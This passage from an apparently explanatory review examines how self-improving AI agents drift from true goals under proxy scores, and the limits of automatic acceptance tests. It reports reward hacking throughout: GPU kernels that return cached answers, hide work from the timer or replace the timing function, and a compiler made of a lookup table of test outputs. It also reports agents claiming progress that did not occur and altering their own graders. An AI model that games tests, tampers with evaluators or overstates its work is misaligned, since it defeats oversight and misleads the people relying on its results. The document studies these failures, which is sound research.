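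1. The evaluator runs the kernel and compares its output with the correct one.
2. The kernel computes the right answer and stores it under the input's memory address.
3. The evaluator runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input to measure its average time.
4. The kernel finds the stored answer under that address and returns it without computing anything.

A kernel that returns a stored answer in 0.02 milliseconds instead of doing a 2-millisecond calculation appears to be 100 times as fast as it is. In training, the data change at every step, so the kernel either does the full calculation or returns an outdated answer. Agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) also achieved implausible speedups by returning stored outputs that passed the correctness checks. NVIDIA's evaluator now moves the input to a new address before each timed run and checks correctness on several random inputs.

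Some agents also lowered their measured time by sending calculations to a queue that the timer didn't cover, which is possible because a graphics processor can work through several queues of tasks at once. Others replaced the timing function, which is tampering with the grader. The agents had no authority to change the evaluator, but their code ran alongside the timer and could alter it.

A fake kernel can pay off without looking fast if the grader also rewards correctness. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 with a reward of 0 for an incorrect kernel and

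1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

for a correct one. Some of the programs they caught called the existing PyTorch operation and then passed the result through a custom kernel that merely copied it. Others added zeros or multiplied by ones. A fake that ran at the same speed as the baseline would earn 0.55. A real kernel twice as fast would earn 0.77, but an honest attempt with a bug would earn nothing, so on a hard problem the fake is the safer choice. The researchers therefore gave no reward to programs that never launched a custom kernel, and used GPT-5 as a judge to look for subtler fakes.

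NVIDIA's 14.5% is much lower than Weco's 73.8% partly because NVIDIA counted submissions in which its checks found an exploit, whereas Weco counted final kernels that brought no gain in training. Weco's examples include kernels that work only for a few input sizes and kernels that don't support gradient calculation, which training needs. An agent could produce either kind while trying to do well on the test it had.

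### More steps and self-review

The gap between public and real success on KernelBench widened as the search went on. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 points at step 100. The study's abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but they must measure something else, because every configuration had a hacking rate above 57.8% on KernelBench.

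Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly exploit the test. This would fit best-of-n sampling, where a longer search makes a rare exploit more likely to be selected. But the gap between public and real gains could also widen without any change in the agent's tendency to hack. For example, 40% of tasks might have a public gain at step 10 and 14% a real one, with these figures rising to 85% and 27% by step 100. The gap would grow from 26 to 58 percentage points, but real gains would almost double, and at both stages about two-thirds of the public gains would not be real.

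The self-review was meant to reduce hacking. The model received the versions so far, the changes between them and their scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the test. If it found signs of hacking, later prompts included a warning. The public score still determined which versions were kept. The table gives the share of optimisations that counted as hacking.

| When the model reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
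|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps and reviewing each new best score both lowered the KernelBench rate, by 17 to 19 points. The first result needs repeating, because there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps would help when reviewing 10% or 20% doesn't. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because the review comes just after a suspicious jump, but the same rule raised the ALE-Bench rate by more than 20 points. Chance may explain part of that rise, since each ALE-Bench figure comes from about 90 runs on only ten problems, but there is no sign that the remedy carries over between kinds of task.

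### Programs with thousands of lines

The 30 tasks in SpecBench range from a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to the core of an operating system. The researchers' own solutions have about 1,500 lines of code for the first and 110,000 for the second. An agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure of hacking is

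gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their pass rates on hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two rates tended to be larger for weaker models. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points across all three search methods the researchers tried.

The gap also tended to grow with the length of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The relationship is loose, with an R² of 0.21, and part of it may come from having fewer tests per line. Tasks under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, while those over 25,000 lines had 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or about a ninth as many per line.

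In the most extreme case, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. One version, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For a later version, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, where the new version looked up the answer to each test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it over the real compiler because of its higher visible score.

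Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining tables. Zhao and colleagues accept that this isn't deliberate hacking, although it contributes to the gap in the same way.

A program can score higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones even if nobody optimised it against the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite from SpecBench's. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap was 55 points for the autonomous agents that used one of the search methods on this task. Almost all the compiler's failures were on invalid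 programs that it should have rejected, which its own test suite had never covered. Some of the agents' gap may therefore reflect requirements that the visible tests leave out, and not only the pressure to pass those tests.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and with two of the three search methods the typical gap grew in later steps. Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth about nine points. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers attribute this to the agent's difficulty in meeting the conflicting demands of the larger set of tests.

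### A lineage of agents that hacked less

Weco's researchers later found a case in which hacking fell as agents were revised. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code around a research agent's model. Each round has four steps.

1. An outer agent rewrites part of the research agent, such as how it searches or what goes into its prompts.
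2. The new research agent works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. It sees only public scores and returns one solution to each task.
3. The system scores these solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade.
4. The new agent replaces the incumbent if its grade is higher.

The outer agent saw the grades, but the research agent never saw the private scores behind them. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a loop that relied on public scores could have accepted changes that were rejected because of their private grades.

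None of the selection tasks involved GPU kernels. To measure hacking, the researchers had four agents optimise kernels, then put the optimised kernels into programs that train three kinds of AI model, giving 38 kernel and program pairs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Research agent | Pairs counted as hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Incumbent after step 47 | 15 of 38 | 39% |
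| Incumbent after step 85 | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Human-designed | 15 of 38 | 39% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier KernelBench rates because the rule for counting hacking was different. Here, a pair counted as hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast on its own and either less than half of that speedup carried over to training or the training program crashed. A kernel that is three times as fast on its own but makes training only 1.1 times as fast counts as hacking under this rule, but not under the earlier one.

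In the earlier kernel study, a longer search by public score was associated with a wider gap, whereas in AIDE², a longer search by private grade was associated with less hacking, even though the research agents still used public scores within each task. This suggests that the effect of a longer search depends on which score is used to select what survives. But the kernel runs lasted only 20 steps, so the later agents might still hack more in a 100-step search.

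The fall from 55% to 32% is also weakly supported because it was measured on only 38 pairs. If the pairs were independent and both agents equally prone to hacking, a difference of at least nine pairs would occur about one time in fifteen. Both agents faced the same pairs, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many results changed in each direction. If nine pairs improved and none got worse, the fall would be unlikely to be chance. If 15 improved and six got worse, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is only three pairs. The figures also come from a single lineage, although the system completed two other runs.

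Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced the hacking because they tested the agents only after several changes had accumulated. Five accepted rewrites separate the original agent from the one at step 47, and two more lead to the final agent. One candidate is a line in the final agent's prompts that reminds the model that private data will determine its score and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Another change, a rule against choosing lucky high scores, is an unlikely cause because it never changed which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the agent's runs.

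The final agent had also changed how one of its graders worked. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the private scoring program and erased the results for all the others, so the agent added a patch to prevent this. The researchers regard this as a repair, and it served their aims. But it also means that the agent could affect part of the private evaluation, just as kernels could affect the NVIDIA timer that measured them.

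## What an automatic acceptance test can guarantee

Each acceptance test described so far let some bad changes through, blocked some good ones, or both. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can avoid both mistakes in every case. They treat the agent, the candidate, and the acceptance test, or gate, as programs. The gate reads the other two and must always stop with a yes or a no.

A gate is sound if it accepts only changes that raise the true score, and complete if it accepts all such changes. Achieving both is difficult, although either is easy alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

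### A candidate that reverses the verdict

In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The incumbent outputs 0, so its true score is 0.

1. It runs the gate on the incumbent and itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject this candidate. If it accepts, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If it rejects, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

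Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can pass its own code to the gate. Programmers often write small programs that print their own source code.

The argument applies to any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. For the contract agent, the candidate would contain both a careful summariser and a careless one, and would use the careless one if the gate accepted the candidate.

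Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Their proof also constructs a specific candidate that defeats the gate, and the same construction works against programs that search for improvements.

### Searching, chance and secrecy

No search can be guaranteed to return an improvement whenever its list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. This is an easier task than a gate's, since the search doesn't have to judge every candidate. Suppose the first proposal runs the search and outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and every other proposal is a copy of the incumbent. If the search picks the first proposal, that proposal is no better than the incumbent. Otherwise, the first proposal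 is an improvement that the search missed.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips ten coins and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. A second gate could run the first on all 1,024 sequences of heads and tails and accept if at least half lead to acceptance. The second gate would always be right without using chance. The first theorem rules out such a gate, so the coin-flipping gate can't exist.

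Hiding an acceptance test's code makes it harder for an agent to construct the candidate that defeats the test, but that candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Moser and colleagues add that hiding the code can become less effective, because an agent can learn to predict the test's verdicts from earlier ones. The theorems don't apply to a test that relies on a person's judgment, though that person may judge badly.

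### Accepting only proven improvements

A designer can keep soundness and give up completeness. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. The machine starts with a program that acts in the world, another that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms that formally describe its hardware, code, environment and utility. The utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

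The search tries programs that write proofs until one proves that a particular rewrite has higher utility than carrying on unchanged. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof search. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a general problem-solver that needs a very long set-up phase, but the machine could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A short proof shows that the machine would do better to abandon the set-up and press the lever.

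The alternative to switching now includes making any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that it isn't worth waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent.

The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove, and Moser and colleagues explain why such improvements will always exist. A program can list every improvement that follows from a given set of axioms by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list every true improvement. Showing that a candidate improves on an incumbent that scores 0 requires showing that the incumbent will never output 1, and an incumbent still running after a million steps might output 1 on the next. Whatever axioms the designers choose, a sound proof-checking gate will miss infinitely many real improvements.

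Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, arguing that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have improved a lot by testing their changes, and a rule requiring proof would probably have blocked all of those changes.

A proof covers only the utility stated in the axioms. If that utility is a reward signal, and the machine can prove that interfering with the sensor would raise the signal, the interference counts as an improvement. The axioms can also be consistent but describe the environment wrongly.

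### What time limits restore

The other option is to keep both properties but apply them to a more limited score. Moser and colleagues limit how long each program may run, how many proposals the search considers, and how long it waits for each proposal. The search runs the incumbent and then each proposal up to the time limit, and returns the first proposal that scores higher. It always stops, any program it returns improves on the incumbent, and it finds an improvement if there is one among the proposals it considers. These guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit.

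The earlier trick now fails because the search allows every candidate to use its full time. A candidate that ran the whole search before answering would exceed its own time limit and score 0. The limits can vary from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

### Accepted updates that lower the true score

Moser and colleagues also show that such a gate can accept one change after another while the true score falls. Suppose an agent has six tasks. The proxy score is the number it solves within the time limit, and the true score is the number it eventually solves.

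| Version | Solved in time (proxy score) | Solved late | Never solved | Eventually solved (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the three updates makes the agent fast on one task and unable to solve another. A gate that is sound and complete for the proxy score must accept all of them. None of these programs runs the gate or tries to deceive it.

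Whether the agent has become worse depends on what it is used for. It now completes three more tasks for a firm that needs every answer before a deadline, but three fewer for a firm that can wait overnight.

The remedy is to keep the short limit for each round and occasionally re-evaluate with a longer one. If the longer limit lets the late answers finish, the four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3. The loop has to keep its earlier versions for this, because the latest version's 3 out of 6 shows a loss only when compared with the original's 6.

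Re-evaluation can be slow. With a limit of one minute per task, testing a version on all six tasks takes at most six minutes. With a limit of one hour, it takes up to six hours, so testing once every ten rounds adds an average of up to 36 minutes per round. Even the longer limit can miss failures, because the same sequence of updates works with programs that take more than an hour. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

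### How well the evidence separates good changes from bad

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, by Guo and colleagues, gives a bound that applies whether a gate lacks the evidence it needs because of a time limit or for any other reason. The bound compares the evidence a gate receives about good changes, which don't lower the true score, with the evidence it receives about bad changes, which lower it.

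Let A be the set of results that lead the gate to accept. Let P₊(A) be the probability of such a result for a good change, and P₋(A) the probability for a bad one. The rate of false rejections is 1 − P₊(A), and the rate of false acceptances is P₋(A). Adding them gives

false rejections + false acceptances = 1 − (P₊(A) − P₋(A)).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of results. The difference for A can't exceed it, so

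false rejections + false acceptances ≥ 1 − TV.

Suppose 90% of good changes pass the agent's own tests, but so do 70% of bad ones. These pass rates differ by 0.2, so for any gate that uses only the pass/fail result, the false rejection and false acceptance rates must add up to at least 0.8. A gate that accepts every passing change reaches this minimum, since it rejects 10% of good changes and accepts 70% of bad ones. Accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a total of 1. If half of all proposed changes are bad, 44% of those that pass are still bad.

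More tests help if their errors are independent. With ten such tests, a gate that requires at least nine passes would increase the distance to 0.59 and reduce the total error to 0.41. If all ten tests make the same mistakes and so always agree, the distance remains 0.2.

Guo and colleagues apply the bound to evidence that the agent can see, but the derivation doesn't depend on who wrote the tests. An outside audit helps only if it separates good changes from bad ones more clearly. For example, an audit that passed 95% of good changes and 20% of bad ones would reduce the total error to 0.25 (0.05 + 0.20).

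### Limiting mistakes over a whole run

Even a small error rate adds up over hundreds of rounds. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total by replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test on fresh examples. Each comparison gets its own permitted chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. If the permitted total is 5%, the kth comparison can receive

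0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The test allows at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a non-improvement in the first comparison, 0.83% in the second and 0.05% in the tenth. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts, so there is at most a 5% chance that the agent will ever accept a non-improvement.

The method needs many examples. By a formula Wu and colleagues give for one simple test, about 9,500 examples are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of five percentage points at the first comparison, and about 20,000 are enough at the hundredth. More efficient tests need fewer, but the contract agent's batch of forty would still be far too small.

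Accepting changes on weaker evidence can lead to frequent mistakes. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a system adjusted a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. When the system adopted any change that looked better on eight examples, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of runs.

An automatic acceptance test's guarantee applies only to the score that the designers specify, and only if the agent can't rewrite the evaluator. If the agent marks its own work, the test can show only that the marks went up. The test also isn't guaranteed to accept any real improvements.

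In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how many safe changes a gate might have to reject. Suppose the evidence for safe and unsafe changes follows two normal distributions whose averages are one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept only one unsafe change in a million, its threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, so the gate accepts only about 87 safe changes in a million.

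Scrivens contrasts this with a gate that proves each change safe and therefore makes no false acceptances. But a gate can also avoid the limit by collecting more evidence. If it averaged 25 independent measurements of each change, the averages for safe and unsafe changes would be five standard deviations apart, and it could accept about 600,000 of every million safe changes at the same risk. So Scrivens's figure is a serious limit mainly when repeated measurements contain the same error.

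### A model of declining alignment

In these results, the relationship between the proxy and the true score stays the same throughout the run. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, lets it weaken as the agent changes. The model covers agents that generate outputs, score them and update themselves on the results, including programs that learn by playing against themselves. It treats each update as

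ρ × (the direction that raises the true score fastest) + noise.

The alignment ρ is 1 when the update follows the true score fully and 0 when the two are unrelated. If N is the variance of the noise relative to the squared strength of the true signal, the theorem guarantees an expected improvement when

ρ > (ηL/2) × (ρ² + N),

where η is the step size and L limits how sharply the true score curves. Chojecki then adds a rule for how alignment changes:

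rate of change of ρ = −γ × (speed at which the agent changes),

where γ is a positive constant.

Suppose ηL is 0.1 and N is 4. The theorem guarantees improvement only while the alignment ρ is above about 0.2. If ρ starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 each round, the guarantee ends after about 16 rounds. Later updates may still help, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chojecki proposes refreshing the grader with new human data or a stronger teacher, which moves ρ back towards 1. In this example, fully restoring ρ every ten rounds would keep it at 0.5 or above.

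The decay rule is an assumption, which Chojecki calls heuristic, so the model can't be evidence that alignment declines. The overoptimisation curve for best-of-n gives the rule some indirect support, because there the gain in true quality from each further step also falls steadily with distance from the starting model. But alignment doesn't have to decline in every loop, since in a game such as Go the rules determine the winner however much the player has changed.

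The theorem also assumes that systematic error in the grading is negligible. If the agent makes the same error when working and when grading, that error is systematic, so the guaranteed improvement may not occur, even before alignment begins to decline.

### Whether worst cases matter in practice

One objection to the impossibility theorems is that they concern worst cases, while an ordinary loop tests perhaps a few hundred candidates, none designed to defeat the test. Schmidhuber made an early version of this argument, noting that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for restricted settings.

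*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that certainty can be much harder to achieve than a low error rate. In its simulations, a learner asks a teacher about a hidden yes-or-no rule and must decide when it can stop asking. In one set of 600 tasks, 99% of the inputs came from a limited part of the possible range. A statistical test that tolerated errors on 2% of inputs let the learner stop in 91% of tasks, after which its error rate averaged 0.3%. A test that required certainty about every possible input let it stop in only 5% of tasks. The two tests used different numbers of the teacher's answers, so these results don't compare them on equal terms.

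The objection largely succeeds against the first two theorems. Real loops have time limits and finite lists of proposals, and none of the agents described earlier ran its own acceptance test and reversed the verdict. Their failures had a simpler cause. When the coding agent removed the markers from its log, its measured score rose, so even a sound and complete test for improvements in that score would have accepted the change.

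A grader with a low error rate on ordinary cases can still be unsafe. Lu's 0.3% error rate applies when the mix of inputs stays the same. An agent that keeps its highest-scoring candidates changes that mix by favouring those the grader wrongly scores highly, which is how exploits that made up 1% of candidates could be selected most of the time.

The six-task example is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require unlimited running time or a candidate that runs the gate. It is still a constructed example, so it shows that a series of accepted updates can lower the true score, but not how often this happens.

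The bound from Guo and colleagues applies to every gate, so it isn't a worst-case result. How serious it is depends on the distance between the two kinds of evidence, which a designer has to estimate for each loop. In the Atari experiments, programs that did worse than random play had almost the same average self-scores as the rest. To estimate the distance, a designer could use an outside check to sort a sample of past changes into good and bad, then compare the agent's scores for the two groups. A small sample tends to overstate the distance, because some threshold will usually separate the groups by luck.

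## When the drift was detected and when it was missed

In all six cases, the score that guided the loop looked healthy while the work stagnated or got worse. The table shows what revealed each problem.

| Case | What the loop revised | What produced the score | What went wrong | What revealed it | What looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays and maths answers | Essay text or model weights | The model that wrote them | Marks rose without better work | Human markers or an answer key | The model's marks, and many verdicts from other models |
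| Training by vote | Model weights | The model's most common answer | The same answer to every question | Accuracy on held-out problems | Agreement between answers |
| Contract review | Prompts | Model judges and a program that read reviewers' labels | A deleted rubric, stock phrases, copied answers, lost tax rules | A human audit, a faulty test case, unchanged precision | Pass rates and average error |
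| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's program | A function that searched the agent's log | The markers it searched for disappeared | The change in the code | A perfect score |
| Atari games | A game-playing program and its tests | The agent's tests | Programs that did worse than random play | Hidden games | Self-scores of 0.70 or more |
| GPU kernels | Code | A speed test the agent could run | Kernels that were fast only on their own | Training runs that used the kernels | Speed in the public test |

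In four of these cases, the researchers had set up an independent measure in advance. In the contract and Darwin Gödel Machine cases, the clearest evidence came from people who read the loop's output. These six cases can't show how often drift goes unnoticed, because a loop with no outside measure and no human reader would leave no record of its failure.

Some warning signs appeared inside the loops. When the voting run collapsed, the model's outputs suddenly moved much further from those of the original model. The copied contract answers and the missing markers both came with a perfect score. These signs are useful for deciding where to look, but real progress can also produce them.

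### Stagnation mistaken for progress

An agent's account of its own work can be useless as evidence even when the agent isn't exploiting anything. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit the pages of a web app to attract more sign-ups. After each edit, a simulator counted how many of a fixed group of artificial users signed up. The count depended on page size, text length, the number of steps and whether there was a clear sign-up button. The agent couldn't reach the simulator over the network or read its records.

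The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit, testing each in three runs of six edits. The first relied on the agent's word. In the second, a stronger model judged the edits after reading the edited files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third kept an edit only if the sign-up count rose.

The agent claimed an improvement after each of its 54 edits, but sign-ups did not rise after 30 of them. The table shows average sign-ups per run and counts calculated from the published rates.

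| What decided | Unhelpful edits kept | Helpful edits kept | Best sign-up count | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The stronger judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The sign-up count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The last row has no mistakes by definition, because its rule is also the measure of success. The judge's record is more informative. If the judge had kept nine of the 18 edits at random, it would have done at least this well about a third of the time.

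In one run that relied on the agent's word, the first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and making the page clearer. The agent then added a line about other users, an email box and a testimonial. These are standard marketing techniques, and the agent described each as an improvement, but sign-ups fell to 91. Once the agent ran out of obvious improvements, the plausibility of an edit no longer predicted whether it would raise sign-ups.

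The judge could see that an edit made the page larger, but it could not know how many sign-ups a larger page would lose. The same judge made no mistakes on another task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having exactly three steps. The agent's own approvals were still unreliable on that task, since half of the edits it approved achieved nothing. A separate judge can therefore be enough when the evidence of success is in the work itself.

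Park and Choi chose the simulator's features and weights, so the size of these effects depends on those choices. Their sign-up count is also a proxy. When the agent removed an email verification step, sign-ups rose by seven, but the judge rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users. Park and Choi count this as the judge's mistake, although many firms would agree with the judge.

The idea for the experiment came from a consumer website where an agent had worked for six weeks and judged its own progress. The agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero.

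### Memories that agents score themselves

An agent can also reuse its mistakes as examples. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by storing past attempts, without changing the model. Each attempt is stored with its task, the agent's answer and a score, and the agent looks up earlier attempts to guide its work on new tasks.

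The agent scores itself, and the scores are often too high. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct. The figure was 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the models can't be ranked directly because the researchers established the correct answers in different ways.

The effect of a generous score on later work depends on how the agent retrieves memories. If it retrieves them by score, an overrated mistake comes up more often. If it retrieves them by similarity, the mistake comes up no more often, but the agent relies on it more because its score is high.

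Asadolahi and colleagues modelled the feedback with figures from BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent must turn into database queries. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. They estimated the agent's error rate on new questions as

e = 0.32 + 0.38p.

The agent marked 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct. The share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is therefore

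0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

With p at zero, this gives 28%. Putting 28% back into the first formula raises the error rate to 43%, which raises the share of wrong memories to 39%. The process settles at 45%, close to the observed 42%.

That match is weaker evidence of feedback than it seems. An agent that finds one kind of question hard will store wrong answers to those questions and keep failing them, whether or not the memories mislead it. The relationship held within each of three difficulty levels, but those levels are broad. The formula's 32% is also far below the 47.6% error rate of the agent without any memory, so it probably comes partly from easier questions.

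Even with accurate scores, an agent can damage good memories by rewriting them. In *Useful memories become faulty*, Zhang gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and had it repeatedly condense them into notes. With these notes, the model failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without any memory. An agent that kept or deleted the original records, without summarising them, did at least as well as every rewriting method tested.

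### When a second judge helps

The obvious remedy for generous self-scores is a second judge, but the benefit depends on whether the judge repeats the agent's errors. Asadolahi and colleagues prove this with a short calculation. Let b be the error in the agent's score for a memory, and ν the second judge's error on the same memory. If the system moves the stored score a fraction α of the way towards the judge's score, the remaining error is

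(1 − α)b + αν.

The proof concerns the variance of this error, because an error that is the same for every memory leaves their ranking unchanged. It splits the judge's error into a part that repeats the agent's and an unrelated part:

ν = βb + η.

With the best choice of α, the variance of the stored score's error falls by

(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)).

Suppose Var(b) and Var(η) are both 1. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the agent's (β = 0) removes half the variance. A judge with a β of 0.5 removes 20%, and one that repeats the agent's errors in full (β = 1) removes none.

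The paper overstates the result by calling independence a necessary condition. In the formula, the benefit shrinks gradually as the judge's errors become more like the agent's, and disappears only when the judge repeats the agent's errors in full. A judge whose errors ran opposite to the agent's (β = −1) would do better than an independent one, removing 80% of the variance in this example.

The researchers then tried several checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stored and scored. Before any correction, the correlation between the stored scores and the truth was 0.22.

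| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of these three | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| A checker that consulted outside sources | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

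GPT-5.4-nano's errors had little in common with the agent's, but its verdicts didn't indicate what was true, so it made the memory worse. Averaging the three models didn't help much because the errors of the two larger ones were strongly correlated (0.69). The checker with outside sources did far better, but it was also much more accurate, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its success came from independence.

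For the database questions, the researchers used no second judge. A program ran each query and marked the memory as suspect if

- the query failed, timed out or gave different results when repeated;
- the result was empty although the question called for an answer;
- the query searched for a name or phrase that wasn't in the question, which suggested that the agent had copied it from another memory.

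A suspect memory stayed in the store but lost its good score. The program missed many wrong answers, but 90% of the answers it marked were wrong, compared with 46% of all answers. The agent answered 56.9% of questions correctly with corrected memories, 54.0% with its own scores, and 52.4% without a memory.

Averaged over two runs with the questions in different orders, self-scored memory was therefore better than none, and removing some of the false confidence nearly tripled the gain. The correction added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, both statistically significant. The result supports checks based on what happens when a query runs, but it doesn't show that a more independent judge would have done the same.

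### What the cases cover

Even an independent check misses failures that its test cases don't trigger. The GPU kernels and the SpecBench database program both passed their visible tests, and their failures appeared only when a hidden test used them as a user would.

A software project's own tests can leave large gaps of this kind. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite the software around their own model, and measured how many behaviour-changing rewrites a test suite would reject. The project's own tests rejected 25.3%. A search for small but demanding suites produced one that rejected 59.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, and took 3.5 seconds per decision.

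The better suite still let through two in five of these rewrites. A change in behaviour can be an improvement, so a suite that rejects most changes may block good changes as well as harmful ones. Such a suite works best for behaviour that the designers want to keep exactly as it is.

### How many cases are enough

Even a check that covers the right conditions needs enough cases to distinguish a real fall from chance. Suppose a designer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true pass rate from 70% to 65%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases needed is about

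7.85 × V / d²,

where d is the difference to detect, here 0.05, and V is the variance that each case contributes to the comparison. The factor 7.85 comes from the two chosen probabilities.

If each version gets its own random set of cases, V is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.4375. The formula then gives about 1,370 cases per version. Much of that variance comes from one version happening to get harder cases than the other, and testing both on the same cases removes that part.

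When both versions are tested on the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. V becomes the rate of disagreement minus d². Suppose the old version passes and the new one fails on 10% of all cases, and the reverse happens on 5%. The versions then disagree on 15% of cases, V is 0.1475, and about 460 shared cases are enough. The saving depends on how similar the versions' results are. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on 44% of cases and the designer would again need about 1,370 cases.

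A suite of 17 cases, which is within the range of the contract suites, is far too small for this. At a pass rate of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 17) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The fall of five points is worth less than one case. Even with shared cases, the new version would have to fail six that the old one passed, and gain none, before chance became an unlikely explanation. That is a fall of 35 points.

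An acceptance test that allows ties is more likely to pass a worse candidate. With the disagreement rates above, a candidate that is truly five points worse would match or beat the incumbent on 17 shared cases about 42% of the time.

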